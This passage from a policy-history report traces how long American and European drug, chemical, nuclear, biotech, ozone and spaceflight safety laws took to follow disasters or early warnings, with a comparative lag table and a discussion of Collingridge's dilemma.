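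Whether harm came before rules depends on how one counts deaths. Cars had killed 90 Americans by the end of 1901, before New York's brake law, and aircraft had killed far more than 50 people before 1926, so on a cumulative count both industries had their major incident first. But the default threshold is 50 deaths in one event, and no airliner in service in 1926 could carry that many people. The first American airliner crash above the threshold killed 53 people in Maryland in May 1947, 20 years after the federal rules took effect.

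## Drugs and chemicals: from poisonings to approval and control laws

American drug law developed in four steps between 1902 and 1962, and three of them came less than a year after news of a medical disaster. Laws on chemicals have a more mixed history. Governments passed laws within about two to six years of the accidents at Seveso and Bhopal, but workers who breathed asbestos dust waited decades for any rule. The United States took more than a century to ban asbestos.

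### Contaminated antitoxin and the first licenses

In the 1890s doctors began to treat diphtheria, a throat infection that killed many children, with antitoxin made from horse blood. The St. Louis health department made its own antitoxin. In the autumn of 1901 one of its horses, named Jim, developed tetanus. Serum from his blood reached patients anyway, and 13 children died. That autumn nine children in Camden, New Jersey, also died of tetanus after smallpox vaccinations.

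President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902, about eight months after the St. Louis deaths. It banned the sale of vaccines, serums and antitoxins across state lines unless the producer held a federal license, which required an inspection. The licensing rules took effect in August 1903, about eight years after American laboratories began producing antitoxin.

A license of this kind is release approval, the strongest type of rule on the ladder. Congress adopted it after 22 deaths, less than half the default threshold for a major incident. The larger commercial producers favored licensing because careless competitors could scare customers away from the whole industry. American airlines favored regulation for the same reason 24 years later.

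### Honest labels without proof of safety

The 1902 law did not cover ordinary medicines. Members of Congress had introduced more than 100 food and drug bills since 1879, but none became a general law until the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which Roosevelt signed on 30 June, according to *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. No single drug disaster came before it. The immediate pressure came from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which described the filth in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* traces the act to a mix of producer, consumer and bureaucratic interests, with the press influencing its timing.

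*The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* explains that the act prohibited the interstate sale of drugs with false labels about their ingredients or purity. Manufacturers had to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and cocaine, but did not have to show that a medicine was safe. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who had campaigned for the law, expected that his staff would find violations by testing products and explain them to the offenders, who would then comply (Junod, 2018).

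The act was weak even as a labeling rule. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it in 1912 to prohibit "false and fraudulent" claims, so prosecutors had to prove intent to deceive. A jury acquitted the producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that he sold as a treatment for diabetes. The extract was harmless, but, as Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* pointed out, a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. Radithor, a tonic that contained radium and slowly killed its users, was also legal, according to *Part II*, a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Wiley's bureau.

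A mass poisoning in 1930 did not change the law. Thousands of Americans lost the normal use of their legs after drinking "jake", a medicinal ginger extract that people bought for its alcohol during Prohibition. Two partners in a Boston firm had sold it with a toxic additive. They received fines and probation, and one later went to prison. An association that claimed 30,000 victims as members asked for federal compensation, without success. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* attributes the weak response to stigma, because neighbors and even the victims themselves believed that the victims' irresponsibility had ruined their lives. Blaming drivers for road deaths had protected carmakers in a similar way.

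### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new drug that worked very well against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent 633 shipments around the country. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

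On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association (AMA) about several deaths. The FDA heard three days later and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the drug. They traced the company's 200 salesmen and searched thousands of order slips. The agency recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Patients had drunk the rest, and 71 adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

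It was legal to sell an untested or poisonous drug. The FDA could seize this drug only because its label was false. "Elixir" means a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, just over eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths. Manufacturers now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. This requirement took effect immediately, while most of the act took effect a year later.

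Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating frontier AI in a similar way, notes that the agency had only 60 days to refuse. FDA histories describe the rule as approval before marketing, but *New Rules for New Drugs* more accurately calls it notification. The act was a step below full release approval, which requires a positive decision.

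### The bill that was already in Congress

Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced the first version of the law on 12 June 1933, more than four years before anyone took the elixir. Rexford Tugwell, a senior official in the Department of Agriculture, had started the work, and a group of mostly government officials and lawyers drafted the text. David Cavers, a law professor in the group, later wrote the law's history.

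The opposition was broad because the bill affected food growers, drug manufacturers, shops and publishers in every congressional district. Newspapers and magazines mostly ignored the bill, which they feared would reduce their advertising revenue. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Senate passed a version in 1935. The House passed its own in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on which agency should control drug advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House had not acted on it when the elixir went on sale.

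None of these versions would have required the FDA to review a new drug before sale. The drafters were supposed to revise the law but keep the existing system, in which the agency mostly acted after a violation. Cavers later judged that a broader licensing system could not have passed, and he doubted that its scientific problems could have been solved at the time. He thought the elixir might well have killed people even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills, although the agency would have had a sounder legal basis for seizing it. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had assessed their safety. The Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and the House added a similar requirement to the main bill.

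*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the 1938 act to examine the common claim that regulatory laws follow tragedies. In this "tragedy narrative", a shocking event angers the public, and politicians respond with regulation. The competing capture theory holds that industries obtain rules that benefit themselves. Carpenter's 2010 book, *Reputation and Power*, gives a fuller account of the disaster's role in the law. It argues that FDA officials used the disaster to obtain powers they had long wanted, according to Melnick's 2011 review, *Power to the People or to the Professionals*.

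On this account, the political effect of the deaths depended on how officials influenced the public's understanding of them. Early press coverage presented the elixir as a venereal disease treatment that had killed black patients in the South. Then the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking it for a sore throat, according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. FDA officials used the publicity to call for a "governmental licensing system". The two reviews of Carpenter's book disagree about who the victims were. Melnick writes that black men with venereal disease were by far the largest group, while *The Conquering Bureaucracy* calls this inaccurate because the victims were so varied.

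Accounts of the bill's chances before the disaster differ. Melnick calls it "hopelessly stalled," but Cavers wrote that "there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed." Ballentine takes a middle position, writing that most of the arguments were over by 1937 but Congress was not acting. Cavers admitted that his part in the drafting made him a biased judge, but both chambers had already passed versions of the bill, which gives his view some support.

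The opponents also kept winning concessions after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had less power to punish false claims. In June the House approved a provision that apple growers wanted, which would have let a single district court suspend a food or drug rule nationwide, though negotiators later softened it. The disaster's clearest effect was review before sale, the one requirement that could have prevented it. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter himself has said that the sulfanilamide deaths did most to bring about that requirement.

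Without the elixir, Congress would probably have passed a weaker law, perhaps a year or two later. The eight-month lag therefore measures how quickly Congress could finish and strengthen an existing bill. Starting from nothing would have taken much longer.

### Thalidomide: 17 American births and a new law

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. The company withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. By most estimates, it affected 10,000 or more children worldwide.

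In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60-day review period started again. She was particularly concerned about reports of nerve damage in patients, and asked whether the drug could also harm a fetus. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962. But the old law hardly restricted experimental use, and the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors to try on their patients. *Certified Safe* cites an FDA count of 17 abnormal births caused by the drug in the United States.

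The European disaster changed American law partly because Congress already had a drug bill before it. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and introduced the bill in 1961. By the summer of 1962 opponents had removed much of it. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. According to Melnick's summary of Carpenter, congressional staff who supported stronger drug laws had given the reporter the story. The public was also ready to worry about new chemicals. Warsh (2018) points to fear of fallout from atomic tests and to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about the dangers of pesticides, which the *New Yorker* was publishing in extracts.

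Both chambers passed the bill unanimously. President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962, less than three months after the *Post* story and about ten months after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. The FDA now had to approve a new drug before anyone could sell it, and had 180 days to decide. Manufacturers had to prove with controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to notify the agency before testing a drug on people, and researchers generally had to get the patients' consent.

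Critics argue that the law addressed the wrong problem. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), point out that the FDA learned of the birth defects when the public did, and that Merrell withdrew its application voluntarily. An excerpt in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* adds that thalidomide was an effective sedative and that the FDA could already have refused it as unsafe under the 1938 act. *New Rules for New Drugs* also notes that effectiveness was never the issue.

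They are right about effectiveness, and right that the old law kept the drug off the general market. But it did so because one reviewer had doubts about a different side effect and was willing to restart the review period several times. The rules on experimental use also addressed a gap, since American women had received thalidomide through Merrell's supposed trials. The requirement to prove effectiveness was less of a change than it seemed. In Carpenter's account, the FDA had already begun to consider whether drugs worked, reasoning that no one could judge a drug's safety without considering its intended use.

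The number of victims does not explain which countries acted first. Britain had several hundred surviving thalidomide children. It set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* traces to the disaster, but manufacturers followed the committee's decisions voluntarily. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968, and licensing began in 1971. West Germany had thousands of victims but did not require full proof of safety and effectiveness until a 1976 law took effect in 1978. The United States had few victims, but it had an agency that wanted more power and a bill already in Congress.

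### Seveso and Bhopal

Chemical plants differ from drugs in that the people at risk usually live nearby and have not chosen to use the product. On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a factory near Seveso, north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic by-product. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. Officials evacuated more than 700 people, and farmers and officials slaughtered tens of thousands of animals to keep dioxin out of the food supply.

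The European Community adopted its first law on major industrial accidents, the Seveso Directive, on 24 June 1982. Companies that handled dangerous substances had to identify the hazards, take safety measures and prepare emergency plans, and people living nearby had to be told about the risks. The directive came almost six years after the Seveso accident, partly because every member government had to agree. Governments then had until January 1984, seven and a half years after the accident, to put it into national law. Events in Britain also contributed to the directive. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people in 1974, and British officials were already working on similar rules.

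About 40 tons of methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984. Officials later confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. India's parliament passed a general environmental protection act in May 1986, less than 18 months later.

Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of another toxic chemical sent about 135 people to hospital in August 1985. Congress then had both a foreign catastrophe and a smaller accident at home to respond to. President Ronald Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act on 17 October 1986, about 22 months after Bhopal. The act requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release, and local committees to plan for accidents, but it does not require any plant to become safer.

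That requirement came in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, almost six years after Bhopal. Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a rule to protect workers, and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) three years to write one to protect the surrounding community. OSHA issued its rule in 1992. The EPA missed its deadline and issued the community rule in June 1996. The EPA rule required companies to assess their worst possible release, run an accident prevention program and plan their emergency response. Most had until June 1999 to comply, 14 and a half years after the accident.

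After Bhopal, American law first imposed a disclosure duty on companies because it was cheaper for them and easier to write than a required level of precaution. Congress added the precaution requirement several years later, in 1990, after further accidents, including an October 1989 explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Texas that killed 23 workers. California and New York have taken the first step for frontier AI, but the chemical case does not guarantee that the second will follow.

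### PCBs: the same chemical with and without a visible disaster

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily chemicals that resist heat and hardly conduct electricity. American manufacturers began producing them commercially in 1929, and companies used them in transformers, paints and copying paper. By 1937 doctors had reported skin disease and fatal liver damage in workers who handled PCBs and related chemicals.

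The wider danger went unnoticed until 1966, when the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported PCBs in fish and birds. He had been testing samples for the pesticide DDT when he noticed other substances in them. PCBs break down so slowly that they had spread through the food chain far from any factory.

In 1968 PCBs leaked into rice oil at a factory in western Japan and poisoned more than 1,800 people. Five years later, in 1973, Japan passed a chemical control law that restricted PCBs and required the government to examine new chemicals before companies made or imported them. The United States had no comparable disaster. The White House Council on Environmental Quality proposed a federal law in 1971, and President Gerald Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act on 11 October 1976. The act singled out PCBs and ended their manufacture in 1979, 50 years after American production began, although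 companies could keep using them in sealed equipment.

The United States passed its law only three years after Japan, although it had not had a mass poisoning. Jensen's discovery may therefore have mattered as much as the poisoning in Japan, because it gave several governments clear evidence of the same problem. Sweden, for example, restricted PCBs in the early 1970s without a poisoning of its own.

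### Asbestos: a century of warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) compares the date of the first credible warning with the date of effective action for 14 hazards, including PCBs and asbestos. Asbestos had one of the longest gaps.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the "evil effects" of asbestos dust. In 1906 a French factory inspector described about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers. In the United States, an insurance statistician reported in 1918 that life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. British officials reviewed the evidence in 1911 and 1917 and found it insufficient for action. They later commissioned a large study, which found in 1930 that 66 percent of workers with 20 or more years in the industry had lung scarring. Britain introduced its first asbestos dust rules in 1931.

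If any binding safety standard counts, the lag ends in that year. But the rules covered only some factory work, and inspectors enforced them poorly. Researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer by 1955, and in 1960 they linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Some of the cases in the 1960 study were people who had only lived near asbestos mines. In 1999, 101 years after Deane's report, Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use.

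Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so factories could look safe while their workers were already fatally ill. Some early studies made the problem worse by examining only current employees, which left out those who had died or become too ill to work. *Late lessons* cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancer deaths in western Europe over 35 years. It also cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have prevented about 34,000 cases in the Netherlands.

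OSHA set a permanent limit on asbestos in American workplaces in 1972, and the EPA began work on a ban in 1979. After compiling a record of about 45,000 pages, the agency issued a rule in July 1989 that would have phased out nearly all asbestos products by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the rule in October 1991 because the EPA had not shown that a ban was the "least burdensome" way to control the risk, as the Toxic Substances Control Act required. The ban survived only for new uses and a few products.

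The EPA did not try again to ban asbestos until Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type that companies still imported. It gave chlorine manufacturers 5 to 12 years to convert their plants. Companies and trade associations challenged the rule in court, as others had in 1989. The EPA announced in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but dropped that plan in July while the case continued. The final phase-out dates are in the 2030s, more than 40 years after the first attempt.

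### The exemption for products already on the market

The asbestos rule failed in 1991 partly because of how the 1976 act treated existing chemicals. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production, and could go ahead if the agency did not object. Congress had created the same arrangement for drugs in 1938. But about 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without a new review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to prove that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk.

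In almost 40 years, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under this part of the act. They included PCBs, which Congress had itself chosen to ban, and the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans, which damaged the ozone layer. The 2016 reform required the EPA to review existing chemicals in order of priority and to make a positive finding on each new one before it could be manufactured. Chemicals therefore took 40 years to move from notification to approval, compared with 24 for drugs.

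European law had a similar exemption for about 100,000 substances already on sale in September 1981. *Late lessons* criticized the lack of safety data on many of these chemicals. The European Union ended the exemption with the REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007 and requires companies to register existing and new substances with safety data. The last registration deadline for existing substances was in 2018.

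The 1938 drug act also exempted many older medicines, but the 1962 amendments required the FDA to go back and review the effectiveness of drugs that had entered the market since 1938. By 1984 the agency had reviewed 3,443 of these products and found 1,051, almost a third, ineffective. Patients had been buying some of the ineffective drugs for more than 20 years after the law changed.

Legislators have practical reasons for such exemptions. Testing tens of thousands of chemicals at once would have overwhelmed laboratories and regulators, and a sudden ban would have shut down businesses that had invested under the old rules. But exemptions also favor the least-tested products. A company that wanted to replace an old solvent with a safer new one had to notify the EPA, while its competitor could keep selling the old solvent. Measuring regulatory lag to the date a law takes effect can therefore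 understate the lag by decades if most products in use are exempt.

### Lags after visible and slow harms

For visible harms, the table begins with the date of the event or its public discovery, and for slow harms, with the date of an early warning. The last column gives the date the main safety requirement took effect, or the date of the ban.

| Harm | Starting point | First law or rule in response | Main requirement in force |
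|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated antitoxin, US | Autumn 1901 | July 1902; 8 months | August 1903; 22 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US | October 1937 | June 1938; 8 months | June 1938; 8 months |
| Thalidomide, US | November 1961 | October 1962; 10 months | October 1962; 10 months |
| Seveso, European Community | July 1976 | June 1982; 6 years | January 1984; 7.5 years |
| Bhopal, US community rules | December 1984 | October 1986; 22 months | June 1999; 14.5 years |
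| PCBs, US | 1937 | October 1976; 39 years | 1979; 42 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931; 33 years | 1999; 101 years |
| Asbestos, US | 1918 | 1972; 54 years | 2024; 106 years |

The first law came eight months to six years after visible disasters, but 33 to 54 years after early warnings of slow harms. Part of this difference comes from the choice of starting point. An early warning is usually weaker evidence than a group of poisoned patients, and officials in 1898 could not know which warnings would prove correct. Counting from Jensen's discovery in 1966, the first American law on PCBs took 10 years, not much longer than the Seveso Directive. The response to asbestos was slow from any reasonable starting date. The United States banned it 64 years after the mesothelioma study of 1960.

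The selection of cases also exaggerates the difference. *Late lessons* chose hazards that had turned out to be real, and a list of poisonings that led to famous laws leaves out those that didn't, such as the jake paralysis of 1930. A second volume of *Late lessons* (2013) examined 88 warnings that had been called false alarms and judged that only four of them were. This is some evidence that early warnings deserve attention, but the 88 came from published claims of overregulation, so they cannot show what share of all warnings were false.

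Animal studies had linked diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that *Late lessons* also covers, to cancer by the late 1930s. American doctors gave it to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and continued after a 1953 trial found that it did not work. In April 1971, Boston doctors reported a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken the drug, and that November the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing it in pregnancy. The agency had the power to review new drugs throughout this period, but it took about three decades to respond to the animal evidence and seven months to respond to identifiable victims.

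## Technologies that were regulated before a disaster

A forecast based only on cars, aircraft, drugs and chemicals would have a selection problem, because safety laws become famous largely through the disasters that precede them. If a government licenses a technology early and nothing goes wrong, historians tend to write little about it.

When no accident follows a rule, it is also hard to tell whether the rule prevented one or the danger was never real. The cases below can show how strong early rules were and what made them possible, but not how often governments act first, because a list of early rules has the opposite bias from a list of disasters.

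### Nuclear power: a licensing law before the first plant

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress opened it to private companies in 1954, mostly because it feared losing prestige and technical leadership to other countries, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010). From then on, companies needed a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the weapons program and promoted nuclear power. The first large American plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to supply electricity in December 1957. Dresden, in Illinois, the first large plant paid for by a private company, followed in 1960.

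No nuclear power plant had harmed anyone by 1954, but the dangers of radiation were well known. X-rays and radium had injured people since the 1890s, experts had recommended exposure limits since 1934, and the public knew about the bombing of Hiroshima.

The license was a form of release approval that required one permit to build a reactor and a second to load fuel and run it. But the AEC had few fixed engineering standards to apply, because nobody yet knew how well steel would last inside a reactor or what it would take to cause a large accident. It judged each application separately and asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety.

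In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts found that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The commissioners still granted the construction permit, by three votes to one, on condition that the applicants resolve the doubts before starting the reactor. The commission's chairman had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but nobody was hurt.

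Congress reacted to the dispute in 1957 by requiring public hearings on every reactor and publication of the panel's reports. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were part of the Price-Anderson Act, which the industry badly wanted. The act added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million per reactor that private insurers would provide. General Electric had said it would stop work on the Dresden reactor without such a law.

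Early licensing was possible mainly because private nuclear power was illegal until Congress allowed it. Utilities needed a new law before they could begin, so Congress could attach conditions. Carmakers, by contrast, could start selling cars before the rules were settled.

Licensing did not prevent serious accidents. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, 25 years after the licensing law. The accident caused no known deaths, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion, which roughly meets the default threshold for a major incident. Japan also licensed its reactors in advance, and the 2011 Fukushima accident cost the country well over $100 billion.

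*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, still counts civilian nuclear power as a success. It cites an estimate that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, more than the World Health Organization's estimate of deaths from Chernobyl. Governments regulated nuclear power earlier and more strictly than coal because people feared it more, although coal killed more people.

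### Recombinant DNA: a pause, then conditions on grants

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching her summer course, called Berg and urged him to stop the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Berg saw no real danger at first. He later agreed to wait because he could not be sure that his own staff were safe.

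By the summer of 1973 researchers had moved genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated." Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

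In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on their recommendations on 23 June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of laboratory protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

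The guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (National Institutes of Health, 1976). Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them, but most chose to, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The guidelines were therefore close to a required safety level for university laboratories, which could lose their funding, and close to a voluntary pledge for private companies. They do not meet the definition of a binding safety standard because they were a condition of a grant, not a law.

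In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance regulating recombinant DNA research in every laboratory in the city. The National Library of Medicine states that no federal, state or local proposal became law, but Johnson records that several states and local governments had regulated the research by 1982.

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and others would have stopped the research until its risks had been assessed. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH director, attributes this partly to intense lobbying by scientists. He also writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the original drafters should have consulted more experts on infection. Those experts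 thought the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. The NIH relaxed its guidelines several times, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain, which about 80 percent of studies used.

The NIH could act before any harm because it paid for most of the research and the scientists themselves had raised the alarm. National guidelines also gave researchers an answer to critics in several cities who were threatening to restrict or ban the work. Commercial competition soon put pressure on the guidelines. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, breached them during the race to clone the insulin gene. An older law already covered the products that companies went on to sell, so insulin made by recombinant bacteria needed FDA approval, which came in 1982.

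### Embryo research and IVF in Britain

The birth of Louise Brown in England in July 1978 showed that in vitro fertilization (IVF) could produce a healthy child. IVF also allowed scientists to keep human embryos in a laboratory and experiment on them. The main objection was moral, so opponents could make their case without an accident.

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its terms of reference covered "recent and potential developments", according to *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families*, so part of its task was to consider developments that had not yet happened. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 submissions from the public. These views were impossible to reconcile. The committee's 1984 report recommended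 allowing licensed embryo research up to 14 days after fertilization, a limit that an American advisory board had proposed in 1979.

The 14-day limit on embryo research had a biological basis. The primitive streak, the first visible line of the future body, forms at about day 15, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was also easy to accept. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that scientists then found it hard to keep embryos alive at all, so 14 days seemed more than enough.

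Parliament took another six years to legislate. In 1985 Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote and failed only because it ran out of time. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body the same year. A ban was a real possibility, and licensing was a better outcome for them.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* banned creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a license, and no license could permit research beyond the 14-day limit. It also created a regulator that the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* calls the first of its kind in the world. The rule was as strong as release approval, and breaking it was a crime. The act came before any disaster, but it became law 12 years after the first IVF birth, and clinics had been offering IVF for most of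 that time.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) since the early 1930s, first for refrigerators and later for spray cans. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so they seemed unusually safe. In June 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

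American regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans in March 1978, less than four years after scientists hypothesized that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans. These binding limits came before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. They were easy to comply with because many shoppers had already stopped buying the sprays, and companies could use pumps or cheaper propellants. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and solvents, and governments mostly did not restrict those uses.

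In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Proof that chlorine from CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss came only after the negotiations had ended.

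The bans on CFC spray cans came before any visible harm. The Montreal Protocol came after visible damage to the atmosphere but before anyone could identify a victim. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986, when it expected that substitutes would be feasible and that American rules alone would favor its foreign competitors. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Regulation came about 47 years after CFCs were first used, so it was early only relative to what people knew about the harm.

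### Spaceflight: a law that waits for an accident

In 2004, Congress barred the FAA for eight years from issuing most rules to protect people on board commercial human spaceflights, so that the industry could gain experience. Congress has since extended this "learning period" eight times. It now runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (updated 17 November 2026).

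An exception in the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* lets the FAA restrict a design feature or practice that has already caused a serious or fatal injury on a commercial human flight, or has contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The FAA must describe the event when it issues the rule. It therefore cannot issue most passenger-safety rules until an accident or near miss has occurred. Until then, a company must warn its passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

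No passenger or government astronaut has died on a commercial flight, though a test flight in 2014 killed one pilot and injured another. In 2023 the FAA judged that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, advised Congress to let the period expire. In April 2025 an industry committee found no urgent need for change. Even if Congress lets the period lapse, rules will take time. In 2024, when the period was due to end by January 2025, the FAA expected final rules around April 2028. A similar delay after January 2028 would put final rules in 2031.

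Congress postponed protection only for people on board, including passengers who had accepted the risk in writing. It has required a federal license for private launches since 1984, five years before the first licensed launch, to protect people on the ground.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge gave a general reason to expect early rules to be rare or bad. He argued that governments cannot foresee a new technology's effects well, because these depend on how people eventually use it. By the time the effects are clear, governments have lost much of their control over the technology. Companies have invested in it and customers rely on it, so changing it is expensive and many people will resist.

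Recombinant DNA supports the first half of this argument. The scientists who wrote the 1976 guidelines knew so little that they set limits which turned out to be unnecessarily strict. They were still able to act, and they could correct the mistake because each revision was fairly easy to make.

The British embryo law had a different kind of flaw. It prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell "of an embryo", which was how its drafters imagined cloning. The team that cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 instead put a nucleus into an unfertilized egg. In November 2001 the High Court held that the act did not cover embryos made in this way. Parliament passed a separate ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks, and a higher court later disagreed with the High Court. The existing law and regulator made it easier for Parliament to act quickly.

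CFCs fit poorly with the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. They had been in use for more than 40 years when governments acted, and industries worldwide depended on them, yet most countries gave them up. Manufacturers replaced CFCs in spray cans first and in refrigerators later, which suggests that the availability of substitutes mattered more than the technology's age. Airbags and asbestos fit the dilemma better, since manufacturers delayed rules on both for decades.

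In spaceflight, Congress treated the lack of knowledge as a reason to wait. The spaceflight companies on the FAA's advisory committee agreed unanimously that the learning period was "crucial," which is an early sign of the resistance that Collingridge predicted, even though the industry was still very small.

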